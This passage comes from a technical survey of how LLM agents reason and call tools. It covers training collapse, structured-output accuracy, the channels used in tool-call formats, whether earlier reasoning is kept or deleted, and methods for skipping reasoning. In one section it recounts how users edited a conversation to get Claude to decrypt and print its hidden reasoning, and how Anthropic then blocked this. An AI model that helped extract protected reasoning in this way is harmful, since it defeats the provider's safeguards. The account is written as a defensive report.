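| Prompts kept | Best success | Input dependence | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 0.54 | yes |
| Top prompts holding 90% of the variance | 38% | 0.84 | no |
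| The half with the highest variance | 44% | 0.89 | no |
| Those with at least a fifth of the highest variance | 45% | 0.36 | no |
| Chosen by the length of the reasoning | 16% | 0.91 | yes |

The agent with the lowest input dependence solved the most puzzles, while the agent with the highest input dependence solved the fewest and then collapsed. In another experiment, the team kept every prompt but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20. An agent can evidently improve as its reasoning becomes more generic, perhaps because it learns to choose moves without relying on that reasoning.

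Mutual information may still be useful as an early warning. In the main unfiltered Sokoban run, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did. But entropy also spiked in that run, and the first RAGEN study had already linked erratic entropy to collapse. Someone watching for any sudden change in entropy, rather than only a fall, would have noticed the trouble. The run is therefore a poor example of a failure that entropy can't detect, and the quartile experiment is a better one.

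A correct format is no safeguard either. Some runs kept nearly perfect formatting with low input dependence.

### Shorter reasoning is not enough to diagnose collapse

The first RAGEN study found that output shrank during training. *RAGEN-2* describes shrinking reasoning as a behavioural sign of template collapse and shows it in seven environments. The researchers count eight because they include Sokoban twice, once with the filter and once without.

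The reasoning got shorter in both Sokoban runs. Filtering is supposed to prevent template collapse, and on this task it preserved input dependence and improved play, so a fall in length doesn't by itself show that reasoning has collapsed. It could equally mean that the agent dropped padding and kept the part that depends on the puzzle. The failed run that chose prompts by length supports this, since controlling length did not prevent collapse. A sudden fall in length is still a reason to check input dependence.

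Later studies give other explanations for shrinking text. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), reply length fell sharply after about 70 training steps on tasks that call for subjective judgement. The researchers call this "reasoning collapse" and explain that the model improved faster without reasoning than with it, so training favoured short replies. *ReflectRL* (2026), which teaches models to move from correcting flawed solutions to solving problems directly, treats shorter successful reasoning as a sign of efficiency. Its models reached correct answers with substantially fewer tokens and maintained their entropy.

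### Later work has cited the idea more than tested it

*RAGEN-2* appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. By early December, no independent team seems to have published a replication or a detailed criticism of its mutual-information results.

Practical advice still relies on entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning based on failed runs, recommends logging it from the first step. In one example, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on long tasks, raises an alarm only when entropy keeps falling and reward has plateaued. Training then resumes from an earlier saved copy with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Requiring both conditions prevents false alarms when an agent is simply becoming more confident, but the rule would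 not detect an agent whose reasoning stayed varied while no longer depending on the input.

One study gives some evidence against the disputed idea that the KL penalty drives collapse. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a large database of facts. With one reward, the model's tool calls stopped working soon after step 100, but making the KL penalty five times stronger kept training stable beyond step 400. Other penalty strengths did not give a steady pattern, however, and the study did not measure whether the reasoning depended on the question.

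A later reward in the same study led to a different failure. The agent's exact-match accuracy fell from 39.5% to zero within 50 steps, and its average number of tool calls per question fell from three to one. Training collapsed this way with all four random seeds. Sun and Kazakov propose the number of calls as another warning sign, since tracking it takes much less computation than tracking mutual information.

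*T²PO* (2026) instead identifies inefficient exploration as the basic cause of unstable training. Its method uses the model's uncertainty to control reasoning within and between turns, and the researchers report steadier training without any change to the reward. This explanation and the one based on reward variance can both be true, since an agent that explores badly will also tend to produce attempts with similar rewards.

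In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a related gap between what training rewards and what it improves, this time in agents' actions rather than their reasoning. They put a 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version in identical situations and compared their next moves. The trained model chose the better move in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations, yet it completed more games when it had enough turns. Its advantage came after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong move just beforehand, it chose the better move 65.7% of the time. During training on a coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10. An agent's success rate can therefore rise while its individual decisions get worse.

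## Reasoning and tool calls in deployed models, 2023 to 2026

In ReAct, the thought and the action were both plain text, and a developer's parser had to find the action by its label. Companies that sell access to language models have since built the separation of thought and action into their interfaces, starting with the action. On June 13, 2023, OpenAI announced *function calling* in *Function calling and other API updates*. The developer describes each available function in JSON Schema, a standard way to specify the fields of structured data. OpenAI had trained two models to recognize when a request needs a function and to reply with a JSON object of arguments. For example, a request to email Anya about coffee on Friday becomes a call to an email function with a recipient and a body. The developer's code runs the function and sends the result back to the model.

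In *OpenAI*, a blog note from the same day, the software developer Simon Willison called this effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. It had the same cycle of actions and observations, but the call had no field for a thought, so a model could go straight from the request to the arguments, as a no-reasoning variant does.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

A developer can get reasoning back by asking for it in a field of its own. The order of the fields then matters, because the model writes them one after the other. If the answer field comes first, the two draws from the start of the article swap places:

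$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, a).$$

The model chooses its answer with no reasoning in the context, and whatever it writes afterwards can't change that answer.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether strict formats make models reason worse in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse in JSON mode, which forces the output to be valid JSON, than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. Every reply in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before its reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes the same effect in a later experiment, where a structured reasoning prompt stopped helping once the model had to state its conclusion first.

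Besides studying field order, Tam and colleagues compared free text with two kinds of request for JSON, one that left the fields open and one that prescribed them. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores are percentages, averaged over several wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON, prescribed fields | JSON replies that failed to parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
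| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions impair reasoning, and that parsing errors are not the main cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo's result supports them, since it lost 25 points although nearly all its replies could be parsed. Claude 3 Haiku's result is weaker evidence because 60% of its replies failed to parse, so most of its 64-point loss may have nothing to do with reasoning. The effect also depended on the task. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better, probably because it limits the possible answers.

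The main reply came from .txt, which makes software for structured output. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt found that one of the recorded JSON-mode prompts contained the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't mention JSON, the fields or any particular tool. He reran the last-letter task on LLaMA 3 8B with a prompt that listed the fields, with reasoning first, and included a worked example. The model got 77% right when software enforced the format and 73% when it didn't, whereas the original chart showed JSON mode below 10%.

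Kurt's rerun is good evidence that a bad prompt caused that collapse. He also claims that enforcing the format improves performance, which is harder to support with 150 questions, because the four-point gap amounts to only six questions and is less than one standard error. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found Kurt's criticisms compelling but still concluded that structured output can hurt performance.

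### Asking for a format and enforcing it

People in the dispute confused asking for a format in the prompt with *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks every next token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separately measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it on mathematics, science and logic questions. Across six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost no accuracy on average when only the prompt asked for a format. However, one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points in mathematics when software enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

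Letting the model think freely before it started the formatted reply removed most of the loss on these questions. Without such thinking, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in mathematics was 8 points lower in a required format than in free text. With it, the formatted answers were 1 point better. (On writing tasks, thinking first didn't help.)

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, gave a proof that enforcement does no harm under certain conditions. Hold the reasoning $z$ fixed, and let $a^*$ be the correct answer, which the format must allow. At each token $i$ of that answer, let $Z_i$ be the total probability of the tokens that the software doesn't block. Then

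$$P_{\text{enforced}}(a^* \mid x, z) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)}{\prod_i Z_i} \;\ge\; \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z),$$

because no $Z_i$ is greater than 1. Suppose the answer is a single token, and the model gives 0.6 to the correct one, 0.3 to a wrong one that fits the format, and 0.1 to tokens that don't fit. Blocking the last group raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. In tests on open models, enforcement matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and the expected format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules that excluded impossible answers, such as requiring exactly four letters in the last-letter task.

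The proof doesn't cover formats that apply to the reasoning as well. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing such a format can rule out good lines of thought along with bad ones. That may be why other measurements disagree. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, while only asking for JSON changed accuracy by no more than 6 points in either direction. The effect also depends on the model's spare capacity. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while the smaller Haiku scored 36 points lower with JSON on the same task.

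A practical compromise is to leave the reasoning unconstrained and enforce a format only on what follows. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does this within a single reply. The model reasons in ordinary text until it produces a trigger token, and from then on software enforces the JSON format. By then, commercial models were similarly putting reasoning in one part of the reply and structured tool calls in another.

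### A tool that does nothing

In March 2025, Anthropic described one of the simpler ways to add reasoning to function calling, a "think" tool that its Claude models could call. The tool's definition, reproduced in Willison's *The "think" tool*, has a single text field for a thought. According to the description the model receives, the tool obtains no new information and changes nothing except a log. This closely resembles ReAct's ALFWorld prompt, in which the only reply to a thought was "OK."

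Anthropic tested its "think" tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations in which the agent must follow a company's policy. On the airline tasks, success rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when the model had both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline requests. On the easier retail tasks, the tool raised success from 78.3% to 81.2% without an extra prompt. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, it raised success by an average of 1.6%.

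Part of the 20-point gain in the airline test may come from better instructions rather than from the tool. The examples contain advice on handling the policy, and the agent without the tool didn't get them. The same may be true of ReAct's original comparison. With the tool but no examples, the agent improved much less. In a note added to the post later, Anthropic recommends the model's built-in thinking over the tool in most cases.

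### Thinking between tool calls

In Anthropic's interface, a reply is a list of blocks, and the model's built-in thinking has its own block before those that contain text or a tool call. At first, the model thought only once per request. According to Anthropic's example code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet thought before it called a tool but not after the result came back, so it had to choose all its later calls without a new thinking block.

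*Interleaved thinking* removes that limit by allowing a new block after every tool result. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* illustrates the difference with a sales question that requires the model to multiply 150 units by $50, look up average monthly revenue and compare the two. Without interleaving, the model plans both steps at the start and queries the database with no further thinking. With interleaving, it notes before the query that the calculator returned $7,500 and that the database comes next. The calls and the final answer are the same either way, so the example shows where the blocks go but not how they help. They should help most when a result is unexpected and the original plan no longer fits.

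By late 2026, interleaving was automatic on Anthropic's current models. Developers couldn't turn thinking off on several of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, though the models might still skip it for simple requests. Anthropic's main documentation page, *Thinking*, lists some side effects of turning it off on models that allow this. With thinking off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, which the software won't run, and Claude Haiku 5.5 may leave out a call it needs if the developer has also asked for JSON output.

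Developers can also require the model to call a tool. On models that accept this setting, the reply begins with the call and has no thinking block, so the model acts on that turn without reasoning first. The newest Claude models return an error if a request uses this setting.

### One exchange in the gpt-oss format

The most fully documented format is that of gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. The model labels each message it writes with one of three channels: *analysis* for reasoning, *commentary* for most function calls, and *final* for the answer to the user. In the example below, which follows OpenAI's guide (2025), a user asks about the weather in San Francisco.

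| Source | Channel | Content | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | analysis | Need to use function get_current_weather. | Keeps it in the context |
| Model | commentary, addressed to the function | {"location": "San Francisco"} | Runs the function |
| Function | commentary, addressed to the model | {"sunny": true, "temperature": 20} | Adds it to the context |
| Model | final | An answer for the user | Displays it |

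Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. When the model outputs the token that ends a function call, the software stops the model and runs the function. Another token marks the arguments as JSON but doesn't guarantee that the JSON is valid, so a developer who needs that guarantee still has to add constrained decoding.

The channels don't completely separate reasoning from action. OpenAI trained the models to use a web browser and a Python interpreter, and calls to these built-in tools normally go in the analysis channel, in the middle of the reasoning. Software that discarded everything in that channel, as the Sokoban parser discards the reasoning block, would lose actions. The commentary channel can also contain a short plan written for the user.

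### Keeping or deleting earlier reasoning

After each tool result, the software sends the conversation back to the model and has to decide whether to include the earlier reasoning. If $o_t$ is the result that arrives at turn $t$, the two possible contexts are

$$x_t^{\text{keep}} = (x_1, z_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad x_t^{\text{delete}} = (x_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

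With either context, the model can write new reasoning at turn $t$. With the second, it can see what it did earlier but not why. A coding agent that opened a file to test a theory about a bug would find the file in its context but have to work out the theory again.

The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) ran its open-weight model M2 on five agent benchmarks, both with earlier reasoning kept and with it deleted.

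| Benchmark | Kept | Deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

Keeping the reasoning helped on all five benchmarks. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was 11 tasks out of 500, which could be chance, but the gains on τ²-bench and BrowseComp were large. Perhaps a coding agent can recover more of the missing information from files and test results, while a web search produces many partly checked ideas that appear only in the reasoning. This explanation is a guess, since MiniMax doesn't break the results down.

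Raschka writes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that MiniMax preserves the reasoning blocks from one tool call to the next. As with other test-time removals, some of the loss from removing these blocks could therefore come from the unfamiliar context. A model trained with the reasoning deleted might learn to put more into its calls or to rebuild its plan quickly.

The results matter in practice because some software deleted the reasoning by accident. MiniMax blames OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface, which has no way to send reasoning back. The company's published scores apply only when the reasoning is kept. MiniMax's model page lists M2 at 44.0 on BrowseComp, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 at 40.1, but M2 scores 31.4 when software drops its reasoning.

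Keeping all of an agent's earlier reasoning in context gives the model more to read each turn. If an agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning per turn, the context at turn 40 contains 19,500 tokens of old reasoning, and over all 40 turns the model reads 390,000 such tokens. Caching, which lets the provider reuse its earlier computation on unchanged text, makes this much cheaper. Deleting old reasoning changes the earlier text, so part of the cache no longer applies, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes.

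According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), developers should keep the reasoning while the model is still calling tools and drop it once the model has given a final answer. Anthropic requires developers to return thinking blocks unchanged along with tool results. According to unofficial notes by spinchange, Anthropic's models from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards keep the blocks by default even after the final answer.

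### What developers can read

Returning a reasoning block doesn't require being able to read it. The makers differ widely in what they show.

| Models | What a developer receives |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic, late 2026) | A summary or nothing, plus an encrypted copy of the full reasoning |
| Hosted OpenAI models (August 2025) | A summary |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open weights) | The full reasoning |
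| MiniMax-M2 (open weights) | The full reasoning |

Anthropic's newest models return no readable reasoning by default. The thinking block contains an empty text field and a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer sends the signature back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue from its own reasoning. A developer can request readable text, but Anthropic states that this is always a summary written by a different model. The developer pays for the full reasoning in either case.

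OpenAI gives safety as a reason for hiding a model's full reasoning from users. It didn't train gpt-oss's reasoning to the same safety standards as the model's answers, so the reasoning may contain harmful material or reveal a developer's private instructions. OpenAI advises developers who run gpt-oss to show users a summary instead, as OpenAI's own products do.

Anthropic's restrictions also help keep competitors from training models on Claude's reasoning. Encryption alone didn't prevent this, because a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt its earlier reasoning and print it. The interface now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a thinking block have changed since the model wrote it. According to Anthropic, this check covers all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since August 31,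 2026 on Fable 5.1 and the current Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models.

The check also fails when ordinary agents shorten a long conversation by rewriting its early turns. Their developers can have the software drop the affected blocks instead of returning an error, but the agent then continues without its earlier reasoning.

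## 2026: reasoning at some turns and not at others

RAGEN and VAGEN compared agents that reason at every turn with agents that never do. An agent could also reason at some turns and act directly at others, which would use fewer tokens and avoid reasoning where it does harm. By late 2026 researchers had some evidence of such harm and several ways to train an agent to choose when to reason.

### Tasks on which reasoning made agents worse

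In February 2026, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, tested 15 vision-language models in simulated rooms. The models had to control their own movement by choosing a distance in metres or an angle in degrees. Four of the tasks each isolate one skill:

- *Perception*: list the objects in view, where they are and what they rest on.
- *Alignment*: turn until a nearby object is in the centre of the view.
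- *Navigation*: get within a metre of an object that is visible across the room.
- *Planning*: put an object in a given place, using ready-made commands for moving around.

Peng and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with and without thinking before each action. Thinking improved perception and planning but lowered success at alignment and navigation. They call the drops significant but show their sizes only in a chart. The navigation scores are consistent with a test of 144 cases, where a drop would need to be about 12 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

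They suggest that long reasoning interferes with basic actions a model would otherwise do intuitively. Another possibility is that a model can judge a small turn from a picture better than it can put the angle into words. VAGEN's agents also played the grid games worse when they had to write down coordinates from a picture. But a reasoning model can still move precisely. OpenAI's o3 had the best scores of all 15 models on both tasks, with 64% on alignment and 63% on navigation. GPT-4o scored 8% and 50%.

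A month earlier, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined where reasoning helps in a team of small agents. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the *orchestrator*, plans the work and gives jobs to *sub-agents* that search the web, run code or read files. The researchers turned reasoning on or off for each part. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on general assistant tasks (GAIA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (AIME) and questions that combine several facts (MuSiQue).

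| Which parts reason | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Sub-agents | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Orchestrator | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| All | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 10.6 |

Reasoning helped most in the orchestrator, where it added only 0.6 seconds per question because the number of tool calls fell from 2.7 to 1.1. In the sub-agents it added 6.1 seconds and changed the scores little. (The paper states that sub-agent reasoning lowered performance on GAIA, but its own table has a gain of three points, or five questions.)

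The evidence of harm comes from individual cases in which the orchestrator failed with reasoning and succeeded without it. In one, the orchestrator made a mistake in a calculation in its reasoning and never called the code tool. In another, it had a strong belief about part of the question and wrote a search query to confirm it. Without reasoning, it used a neutral query and found the answer in one search. In a third, it concluded that an old version of an online document was inaccessible and gave up before searching.

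Żywot and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how often such failures happen. Skipping a tool can also be the right decision. On AIME, the reasoning orchestrator stopped using tools altogether, and its score nearly tripled. The version without reasoning also made mistakes. For example, it called a nonexistent video tool 15 times in a row. The study is good evidence that reasoning can make an agent skip a tool it needs, but on average these agents did better when the orchestrator reasoned.

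### How often an agent should plan

If reasoning helps at some turns and hurts at others, an agent needs a way to choose. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, set out what the choice depends on. Their agent keeps its latest plan in the context and can either follow it or write a new one. The *planning advantage* is the gain in expected future reward from a new plan $p_t$ over the old plan $p_{t-1}$:

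$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t)=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[V(c_t,p_t)-V(c_t,p_{t-1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is the context and $V$ is the expected reward from there on. The agent should plan only when this gain exceeds the cost. The cost includes tokens and time, but also instability, because an agent that keeps changing its plan may never finish one.

The researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B to plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. It played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and a game of finding a path through a partly hidden network. In both games it did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network game it doubled back most often when it planned at every step, which fits the idea that constant replanning makes behaviour unstable.

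When prompted to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan always or never. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, first to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the 70-billion-parameter model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then trained it further with PPO, adding a small penalty for each planning token.

Without the imitation stage, an agent free to plan did worse after reinforcement learning than one that only acted. An agent that went through this stage and planned did better than one that had learned from the same games with the plans removed. The planning agent also slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 0.387 against 0.379, and wrote 85% fewer tokens.

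Raising the penalty made the agent plan less with little loss of reward. Paglieri and colleagues think that a well-trained agent absorbs some of its planning into its parameters. The thought MDP makes a similar prediction: once the agent's immediate choices are good enough, thinking no longer helps enough to be worthwhile. Written plans could still help the trained agent, though. When a person supplied them, it collected diamonds, the game's final goal, which it never did on its own.

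### Ending a reasoning block early

An agent that reasons at the right turn can still reason for too long. *T²PO* gives a WebShop example where the request was for a men's shirt with the fit type "women". At the sixth turn, the agent only needed to open the next page of results, but it wrote about this contradiction until it reached its output limit and never wrote an action.

The method tries to detect when further reasoning adds little. At each token $t$ it calculates the entropy $H_t$ of the model's next-token probabilities and a confidence score $C_t$, which is high when one token has nearly all the probability. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 (marked with a tilde), it combines them into one measure of uncertainty:

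$$M_t=\alpha\tilde H_t+(1-\alpha)(1-\tilde C_t),\qquad \alpha=0.4.$$

The reasoning ends when this measure has almost stopped changing:

$$\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\big|M_{t-i}-M_{t-i-1}\big|<\varepsilon.$$

On WebShop, $N$ is 20 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, so the measure has to stay nearly flat for 21 tokens. The software then forces the model to write the tag that closes the reasoning and then the tag that opens the action, and the model continues from there. A minimum length prevents very early stops, and any block that reaches 450 tokens ends the same way.

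This rule detects when the model's uncertainty holds steady, which doesn't necessarily mean the model has finished reasoning. The measure could also stay flat while the model copies out a long product name or remains equally unsure from one token to the next.

A second control works between turns. It averages $M_t$ over each turn, and if the average differs from the previous turn's by less than 0.001, the agent discards what it has written and tries again before acting. This is meant to break loops, such as repeating the same search.

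The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. GiGPO is Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, which compares actions taken from the same state. *T²PO* adds its two controls to GiGPO.

| Training | WebShop, 4B | ALFWorld, 4B | WebShop, 8B | ALFWorld, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.6 | 77.4 | 69.5 | 80.7 |
| GiGPO | 73.8 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 85.2 |
| GiGPO with DAPO's filter | 74.0 | 80.9 | 78.4 | 89.1 |
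| *T²PO* | 81.6 | 90.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 |

Results also varied less between random seeds. For the smaller model on WebShop, the spread was 0.4 points, compared with 8.2 for GiGPO with DAPO's filter. The agent wrote about 20% fewer tokens per reply and needed about 25% fewer turns than with GiGPO. On ALFWorld, the larger model's lead over the best alternative was 3.4 points, smaller than the gains of roughly 8 to 12 points claimed in the paper's text. On question answering with a search engine, the average rose only from 53.0% to 54.9%.

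It is less clear which part of the method produces the gain. The next table compares versions of the smaller model on WebShop.

| Control of reasoning | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither control (GiGPO) | 73.8% |
| Retrying similar turns only | 73.3% |
| Early stopping only | 63.7% |
| Both | 81.6% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning length | 79.2% |
| Reward for shorter replies | 65.9% |

Success fell when either control was removed, so the paper concludes that both are important. But compared with GiGPO, which started from the same model and had neither control, retrying alone made no difference and early stopping alone lowered success by ten points. The two controls may only help when used together. A much simpler method, a fixed limit on reasoning length, came within 2.4 points of the full method on success, but was further behind on the score that gives partial credit (85.0 against 93.8).

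Stopping early can also leave a model with a worse answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studied vision-language models that reach a correct answer during their reasoning and then abandon it for a wrong one. This happened at a rate of 10.1% without early stopping, and at 14.1% and 18.4% under two early-stopping settings that shortened the reasoning. The result is a reason not to assume that shorter reasoning is more reliable, though the study tested questions about images, not agent tasks.

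### Finding the blocks an agent could have skipped

*T²PO* shortens the reasoning at each turn, but the agent still writes some every time. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes RACE (Reasoning Adaptation through Cross-Turn Estimation), a method for leaving out whole blocks of reasoning.

It starts from the idea that one piece of reasoning can support several actions. In one of its ScienceWorld games, the agent has to make violet paint. It tries to pick up red paint, but the game returns a message that liquids have to be poured. The agent reasons briefly that it should pour the paint into a glass cup, and does so. Then it pours in the blue paint, mixes the two and selects the result, leaving the reasoning block empty each time.

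To measure this kind of support, the researchers took successful attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at ScienceWorld and WebShop tasks. They deleted the reasoning after a chosen turn but kept all the actions and observations. They then had the model choose an action four times at each later turn and counted how often it matched the original. Some reasoning supported only the next action, and some supported actions several turns later.

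Generating new actions at every turn takes a lot of computation. The researchers found that they could instead check how probable the original action remained, which requires no new text. For an action $a_j$ of $M_j$ tokens in a context $h$, the average log-likelihood per token is

$$\ell(a_j\mid h)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid h)}{M_j}.$$

When this value hardly fell after the deletion, the model usually chose the same action again. RACE uses it to decide which blocks to remove from a finished attempt:

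1. Calculate $\ell_j$ for every action with all the reasoning in place.
2. Starting at turn 2, delete the reasoning block $z_t$ and recalculate the value for the action at that turn and for all later actions. Call the new values $\tilde\ell_j$. Reasoning at later turns stays in place.
3. Accept the deletion only if no action loses more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\ell_j-\tilde\ell_j\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } j\ge t.$$

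4. If the deletion passes, replace the old values with the new ones. Otherwise, restore the block. Then test the next turn.

The first block always stays. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, which allows the typical probability of a token in the action to fall by about 0.1%.

In an example with three turns and invented likelihoods, a shopping agent searches for individually wrapped chocolates, opens the first product and then opens its features page. In its second block of reasoning, the agent notes that the product has the right name and price. In the third, it notes that the page doesn't mention wrapping and concludes that it should check the features.

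| | Action 1: search | Action 2: open product | Action 3: open features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasoning in place | −0.0200 | −0.0100 | −0.0300 |
| Block 2 deleted | −0.0200 | −0.0104 | −0.0305 |
| *Fall* | | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| Blocks 2 and 3 deleted | −0.0200 | −0.0104 | −0.2505 |
| *Further fall* | | | 0.2200 |

Deleting block 2 lowers both affected values by less than 0.001, so block 2 stays out. Deleting block 3 as well lowers the value for the third action by 0.22, so block 3 is put back. Without it, the average token probability for that action would have dropped from about 0.97 to 0.78. The shortened attempt has reasoning at turns 1 and 3 but not at turn 2.

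Checking later actions preserves reasoning that becomes useful only later. If block 2 had contained a fact that the agent needed at turn 3, the third value would have fallen and block 2 would have stayed, even though the agent could have opened the product without it. The order of the tests also affects the result. If two blocks contain the same fact, the earlier one can be removed because the later one is still there, but the later one may then have to stay.

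### Training the agent to skip

RACE uses the test in two stages of training. In the first, the researchers collected successful attempts by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, deleted the blocks that passed the test, and trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate what remained. In the second, they trained the agent with GRPO and ran the test on each of its own successful attempts.

RACE leaves the tokens of removable blocks out of the GRPO update, so that success doesn't reinforce them, but still trains the actions that follow. It also adds a term that teaches the agent to close the reasoning block at once on those turns:

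$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{close}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{close}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in S}\log\pi_\theta(e\mid\tilde x_t).$$

Here $S$ is the set of turns with removable reasoning, $\tilde x_t$ is the context without the deleted blocks, $e$ is the token that ends the reasoning, and $T$ is the total number of turns. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 0.02. A turn adds 1.61 to the sum if the agent gives a probability of 0.2 to closing the block immediately, and 0.11 if that probability is 0.9.

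The main alternative in the comparison is AdaptThink, a 2025 method for models that answer single questions. Cheng and colleagues adapted it to agents by giving each successful attempt a bonus reward of 0.05 times the share of turns without reasoning. An agent that succeeds while skipping reasoning on six out of ten turns gets an extra 0.03. The bonus is the same whichever turns the agent skips reasoning on, whereas RACE singles out particular turns.

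GRPO can magnify this small bonus just as it magnifies a format penalty. Suppose four attempts all succeed and skip reasoning on 20%, 40%, 40% and 60% of their turns. Without the bonus, their advantages would all be zero. With it, the rewards are 1.01, 1.02, 1.02 and 1.03, and the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. On tasks the agent has already mastered, training therefore pushes it to skip reasoning as strongly as it pushes it to succeed on other tasks.

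### Tokens saved and tasks solved

The researchers tested the agents on ScienceWorld, WebShop, AppWorld and DeepSearch. AppWorld has everyday jobs that involve several simulated apps, such as finding a file and emailing it to a relative. DeepSearch has questions that the agent answers with a search tool. The table gives the success rate and the average number of reasoning tokens per attempt for each way of training Qwen3.5-9B.

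| Tasks | No training | Ordinary imitation and GRPO | AdaptThink | RACE | Tokens saved by RACE against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 18.52%, 2,210 | 74.55%, 2,073 | 64.49%, 1,252 | 73.28%, 1,403 | 32.3% |
| WebShop | 15.60%, 2,713 | 52.00%, 2,702 | 44.60%, 748 | 53.40%, 535 | 80.2% |
| AppWorld | 46.15%, 3,134 | 65.30%, 3,545 | 68.72%, 2,381 | 65.13%, 1,900 | 46.4% |
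| DeepSearch | 29.25%, 1,281 | 35.75%, 2,163 | 33.50%, 1,481 | 35.00%, 822 | 62.0% |

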